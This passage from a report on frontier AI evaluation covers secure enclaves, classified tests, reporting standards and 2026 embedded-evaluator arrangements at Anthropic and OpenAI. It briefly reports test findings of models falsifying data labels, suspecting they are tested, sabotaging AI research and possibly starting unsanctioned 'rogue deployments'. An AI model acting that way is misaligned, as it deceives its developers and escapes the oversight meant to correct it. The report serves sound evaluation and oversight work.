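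If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should score higher in the first column. In Tier 4 they score much lower. The held-out problems in that tier may be easier, which could hide a real advantage on the others. Running other companies' models on both groups would help settle this. In Tiers 1 to 3 OpenAI's models do score higher in the first column, but with only 53 held-out problems the gap would have to reach about 15 points to stand out from chance. The held-out sets are therefore good evidence against gross cheating, but they could easily miss a small advantage.

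The 20 withheld problems also become less secret when Epoch uses them. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on them by hand through the ChatGPT website, so their text passed through OpenAI's servers, though the solutions didn't.

### Lending the model to the builder

Test builders who get access to another organisation's model can run their own test and adjust how they elicit the model's abilities. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes one example. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release and gave the UK AI Security Institute access to it. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability. It could work that quickly because it had already built its cyber tests.

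Developers who lend a model for evaluation rarely hand over its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes among the risks of outside access theft and misuse of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test ends. The paper draws on workshops with developers and evaluators, and Google supported the work.

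When a test is classified, the organisation that builds it has little choice but to run it too. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knows which details would help someone to build a nuclear weapon, and it can't give a classified test to company staff who lack clearance, so since 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models itself. The two later developed a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was able to share, and Anthropic turned them into artificial conversations for testing the classifier. This let the agency's experts contribute to a test that Anthropic's staff ran, without revealing the secrets behind it. With the classified tests, however, outsiders can't check the questions or the marking, and Anthropic learns only as much about its own model's answers as the agency may tell it.

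### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The main software for using enclaves in AI evaluation is PySyft, from the nonprofit OpenMined. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. **Start the enclave.** One side rents it from a cloud company and loads software that both have agreed on. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
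2. **Check the software.** The chip issues a signed report containing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it is running. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects. Any change to the software would change the hash.
3. **Write the code on stand-ins.** Each side can supply a mock model or mock questions, so that the other can write code that works without seeing the real ones.
4. **Upload and review.** The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the evaluation code. Each reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, provided that software confirms they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
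5. **Run and close.** Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring, and on the software having no security flaws. It also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. To show this, the developer would have to commit to an identifier for each version, which Bucknall and colleagues think is possible without revealing anything about the model.

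### Two trials

The first trial, in 2024, tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute the result. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset.

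In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both the model's weights and the test prompts were real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never put to any model, covering subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model on its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators never saw the weights.

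The trial shows that two organisations will trust an enclave with real assets, which is what the earlier one couldn't show. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts the evaluators used or how the model scored, so it says little about the quality of the resulting evaluation. It also had three important limits:

- **Scale.** The model is a small one and ran on a single H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.
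- **Unseen code.** Google couldn't rewrite all of the model's software to use open components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it couldn't inspect.
- **Google's several roles.** Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the enclave. The company with the most obvious interest in the prompts was therefore also vouching for the box that hid them.

An independent cloud company and verification service could remove the last of these limits fairly easily. Human effort may be harder to reduce. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. If every new scaffold needed a 28-minute approval like the one in 2024, trying 20 would take more than nine hours of joint meetings. Changing the wording of a prompt should be easier if the approved code treats prompts as data. Enclaves therefore suit finished question sets much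 better than agent tests whose scaffolds evaluators still need to adjust.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to lend an evaluator a version of the model without safeguards, because a developer that can't see the prompts or answers can't tell whether the evaluator is collecting instructions for a weapon. The two sides could agree that only the scores leave the enclave, but then nobody could read the transcripts.

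### What builders miss when they don't see the run

Builders find mistakes in their tests by reading transcripts. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted FrontierMath, yet *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the collection. A developer that runs someone else's test may well notice a correct answer marked wrong, but it sees only its own models' answers and has no duty to report the fault.

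The software that runs an evaluation can also fail. Epoch's scaffold kept timing out when testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, so Epoch entered the problems by hand. The model scored 31 percent, while the previous record was 19 percent. If Epoch had received only a final score from someone else's run, it might have mistaken the timeouts for wrong answers.

Elicitation is harder when the builder and the developer keep secrets from each other, because the builder knows the test and the developer knows the model. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's regret, after an audit by the group now called METR, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. They reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from better access and information, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. That extra work seems reasonable when getting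 the developer's help would reveal the test, but it is harder to justify when the test has no secrets and the developer could quickly fix a broken prompt.

A result can also mislead when the developer changes the test. ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures from FutureHouse, a research organisation. For its report on o3, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This probably made it a better measure of danger, since a would-be attacker doesn't get a list of options. But nobody can directly compare the new scores with scores on the original, and a reader who knows only the original test could take a lower score as a sign of a less capable model.

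### What the runner should write down

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which mentions the ProtocolQA case, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Several of the standard's requirements would help a builder, or any other reader, judge a run they didn't see.

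| Possible problem | What a report should include under STREAM |
|---|---|
| The developer tested a different version from the one it released | The exact version or versions tested |
| Refusals look like lack of knowledge | The safeguards active during the test, and any changes made to allow for them |
| The developer changed the questions | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, and an example with the model's response |
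| Nobody tried hard to elicit good answers | The elicitation methods, and results under other conditions |
| The automated grader makes mistakes | The grading model and process, and whether anyone compared it with human or other automated graders |
| One run was unusually lucky | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |

STREAM also requires developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If they write that down before the run, they can't move the threshold once they know the score.

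Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company omit those from the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This could work for the nuclear tests too, if the body has people with security clearance.

The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company could fully meet it with a poor evaluation. Its checklist also has no questions about who built the test, who ran it, or whether the builder saw the transcripts. A report should include all three details when different organisations build and run the test.

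Builders can help developers catch a faulty set-up before the run by sending the test with their own scores and transcripts from an open proxy model. The developer runs the same open model first. If the score is clearly different, the two set-ups don't match, and the developer can look for the fault before testing its own model. This check takes few resources, and the builder needs no access to the target model.

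## Do outside evaluators now get enough access and time to build as well as run?

Judging by the few published access periods, outside evaluators usually have time before a release to run existing tests, but not to build new ones on the target model. A few groups got much more in 2026, when they began working inside AI companies.

Deeper access is generally a poor substitute for more time. Evaluators who get a model's activations for five days can hardly collect examples, fit a probe and check it on new kinds of lies. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators typically need more time to use each further form of access. Seeing token probabilities does save some queries, however.

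### How long evaluators get before a release

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists the models the group has tested.

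A few days can be enough to run a finished test, as when the UK institute ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. Thorough elicitation takes longer, and METR was still finding improvements when its 2024 access to o1-preview ended.

Apollo's three-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows that a short period can leave questions unresolved. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples. Given this awareness and the short period, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Finding out whether Astra behaved well because it suspected a test would have taken further experiments on Astra itself.

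Evaluators also need time because models become too capable for existing tests. An evaluator can discover within a few days that a test has become too easy, but needs longer to replace it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the human baselines. This made Apollo less confident that it could identify the limits of the model's abilities.

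Once a model is public, evaluators can use it for as long as they can pay for it. But its safeguards are on, and Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits can make samples too small and that evaluators discover any dangerous ability only after release. This period is still valuable for people building evaluations, because a newly released model is often the best proxy they can get for its successor.

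### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues summarise the relevant parts of its Appendix 3:

- **Elicitation (3.2).** Evaluators should be able to draw out what the model can do, with little risk of missing an ability or failing to notice deliberate underperformance.
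- **Safeguards (3.3).** Evaluators should test how well the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to defeat them.
- **Information and time (3.4).** Where it suits the risk and the method, evaluators should get the system prompt, the document describing the model's intended behaviour, training data, test sets and past results. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

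Twenty business days is four weeks, about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given outsiders more time.

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internals. They need enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing, and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, the Forum recommends that evaluators can too.

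Neither the Code's provisions nor these conditions distinguish access for building an evaluation from access for running it. AEF-1 comes closer, since builders do a lot of exploratory testing, but it sets no number of days. A company could apparently meet the Code's 20-day provision by giving evaluators access for the last four weeks before release, even if they needed much of that time to find out that their tests didn't suit the model.

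### The access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme partly to give the Code's word "appropriate" a concrete meaning. The scheme has three levels, each including everything in the level below. They match these levels to three standards named in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
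| Access to the model | Black-box access, with written reasoning, versions saved during training, a version without safeguards, and filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fully customised fine-tuning, and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a summary of internal results, and how the safeguards work | Tool and run-time settings, and a detailed account of internal test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the design of the scaffold |
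| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large rise in ability | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Companies can choose a different level for each row. For instance, a company worried about revealing its training methods could offer deep access to the model but little information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already offer AL2 without much security risk.

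These levels don't separate building from running either. The difference should show in the time row, but the paper is inconsistent about time. AL1 allows at least 20 business days, yet according to the accompanying text, AL1 evaluators lack the time to rerun tests or design their own. Elsewhere, the paper treats 20 business days as long enough to design, adapt and debug an evaluation.

Whether four weeks is long enough depends on the evaluation. It roughly matches the month that METR once hoped a small, experienced team would need for elicitation, but it is far too short to build something like Zero Energy, which took five months.

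A better rule might set two periods, an early one for building and a later one for running. Evaluators could build the test on a version saved during training, then run it on the version the company intends to release. Charnock and colleagues see a problem with long access periods, because the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators end up testing something different from the released version. Having two periods would also reduce this problem.

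Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a separate four-level scale for how much confidence an audit can give. They come closer to giving auditors a right to build evaluations, because they want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the approach a company has chosen. They say the two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

### What outsiders could build under the 2026 arrangements

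Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. In 2026, several companies went further and agreed to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access closer to that of staff. The arrangements differ greatly in how much evaluators can build.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators can build or adapt |
|---|---|---|
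| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Its own evaluations, run on unreleased models |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, announced in October | Probably a wide range of tests, given employee-like access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Its own tests of selected models and versions saved during training |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one large training run | Its own searches, analyses and elicitation experiments |
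| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Analyses of the models' internals |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Some of its own tests, alongside a review of OpenAI's |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first of these. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw written reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

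METR didn't tie this exercise to a release and tentatively planned another round for late 2026, so it had months to improve its tests in between. But continued access depended on the companies' goodwill. They couldn't veto the public report, but they could redact information about themselves and withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that needing good working relationships affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

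In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Of the six arrangements, METR's probably comes closest to putting outsiders in the position of the developer's own test builders.

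OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups as outside evaluators. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their access can include model versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with OpenAI's researchers, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

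METR's terms at OpenAI most explicitly allow for building evaluations. For one selected reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, METR can set its own priorities and keep revising its searches and elicitation experiments. It can query versions of the model from different points in the run, so it can try a test on an early version and then see how the result changes during training.

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with its own software. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model, so this may be an advance. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement suggests that a company can let outsiders build such tools on its models,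 but it gives less reason to expect that the public will learn much from them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will have the narrower job of reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read raw reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and use some of their own tools and tests. But they can't publish results about internal-only models, and Transluce describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

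The six-week pilot starts in early December and includes the winter holidays, so Transluce probably won't build much new. It may still learn which of OpenAI's tests are weak and what a better one would need. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, and Transluce could use the months after the pilot to prepare.

Of the outside groups evaluating OpenAI's models, Apollo Research has the longest publicly known access period. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. The team also plans to examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can draw it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team has six people for four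 months, or 24 person-months, which is enough in principle to build a substantial new evaluation as well as run it.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. According to Alex Meinke, who heads Apollo's research, OpenAI was treating the work as limited to "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports that OpenAI described the pilot as including access to models, training records and monitoring information, with staff support and computing power. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

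The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI lists kinds of access, while Meinke complains about how much of the company's work they cover. But if Meinke is right, the scope is much narrower than the one announced in November. OpenAI had promised selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, for the first stage alone, and Apollo had planned a second report that would include internal use. OpenAI might have meant to limit only the first stage, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the agreement.

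A narrow scope is less of a problem if Apollo is developing a method than if it is reaching a verdict. Five months earlier, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had suggested starting with a narrow slice of training. The company and the evaluator would pick two nearby versions of a model that behave differently, and study only the training data between them. Studying one part of one model's training could therefore be a reasonable way to develop a method. But it can't show whether OpenAI's models in general try to subvert their developers, which the November pilot was meant to find out.

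Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights should help readers avoid mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one, but they don't give Apollo any more access.

### The case for earlier and deeper access

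Apollo wrote in a July post that evaluators can't learn to assess how a model was trained without seeing real training runs, but companies hesitate to open their runs to evaluators who have no established method. Apollo proposes increasing access gradually, starting with tests of versions saved during training. Apollo would either write a fixed set of tests for the developer to run and receive the transcripts, or get direct access to run the tests itself. It considers direct access strictly more useful because it could keep improving the tests in response to what it found.

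Developers can start running outsiders' tests right away, and Apollo urges them to. But Apollo expects that developers and outsiders will have to work together on methods for inspecting training data. They could practise on an old training run, where a leak would do less damage. The evaluator could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on its private training data. Apollo thinks the evaluator would still almost certainly need to see some raw data to get the instructions right.

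In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version isn't enough, because a model can cause serious harm inside a company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. The post also cites evaluation awareness.

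A day later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from 1 October, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, which became the four areas of the OpenAI pilot. Apollo wants deep, ongoing access to check these claims.

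This argument is strong for claims about training and internal use, because nobody can establish that a model never attempted subversion inside a company by running a finished test in the week before release. It is much weaker for tests of what a model can do, since neither a chemistry question set nor a cyber range requires the developer's training records. More time with the model would help both kinds of evaluator, but access to the training process mainly helps those checking claims about training and internal use.

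Brundage and colleagues want access in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. OpenAI's September principles are similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants some outsiders to test its safeguards with grey-box access and others to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. Reviewing a safety case requires internal records, but attacking the safeguards may require only a few extra controls and permission to keep trying.

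### Security, staff time and delay

Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, Charnock and colleagues note, which can harm a developer even if nobody steals its model. That concern is more pressing now that METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a new training method. Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers, with limits on how much data can leave them, protects bulk data fairly well. For secrets that someone can remember, Apollo offers mainly confidentiality agreements.

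This is a good reason to restrict who sees a new training method, but not to keep evaluators away from models altogether. An evaluation builder can test versions saved during training without learning how the company trained them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators within a company can even improve security, because they get deeper access under stronger controls than they would from outside.

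Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and the people who understand a model best are often the busiest before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a common standard, such as AEF-1, so that companies don't negotiate every agreement from scratch. That should save lawyers more time than engineers, since embedded evaluators still need to ask researchers questions. Those conversations can also come with limits on publication. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

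The objection that outside evaluation delays releases is the easiest to answer. Evaluating the final version of a model can hold up its release, but Apollo expects that assessing training will not, because the assessment can happen while training is under way. Similarly, if evaluators have already written and piloted their tests on an earlier version, they need the final version only to adjust and run them, so more time for building could shorten the wait before release. However, the company would have to let outsiders see an unfinished model, and might worry that they would judge it by faults the company intends to fix.

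### Evaluators who get only public models

Four organisations hold all six arrangements in the table, and three of the six are METR's. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on every leading AI company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise. OpenAI has partly done this by choosing four. Most other evaluators still depend on whatever a company sells to the public.

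Adan and colleagues looked at 12 African evaluation projects from between 2022 and 2025. None documented access to a closed model before release or to its internals, so their findings could come only after the developer had decided to release the model. Several projects relied on free credits from AI or cloud companies. One, IrokoBench, depended on five short-term sources of support.

Unlike the Code, AEF-1 and the levels AL1 to AL3, the framework that Adan and colleagues use separates building an evaluation from running it, based on who controls each. It distinguishes "design authority", which is control over what an evaluation tests and how, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the 12 projects, evaluators who had only design authority never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from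 the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

Kenya's AI safety institute is the clearest case of an evaluator building tests that another evaluator ran. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, organized by the international network of government institutes, its staff built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institute leading the exercise ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's staff worked on Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the scoring problems, but the people best placed to notice those problems had little control over the scoring tools.

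Money explains only part of this. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the network's three published exercises, and the records don't show whether either country chose its role. An evaluation also doesn't always need much money. A South African team with no outside funding tested language tools on rented computers and its university's hardware, though it relied on volunteers to label the data. Such a team can build a model-neutral test and run it on any model it can download or buy access to, but it can't adapt the test to an unreleased model unless a developer gives it access.

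Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing. They also want companies to offer renewable access for several years, including access to model internals where an evaluation needs it. For teams building evaluations, renewable access may matter more than deeper access, because a team that loses access when its credits run out can't check whether its test still works on the next model.
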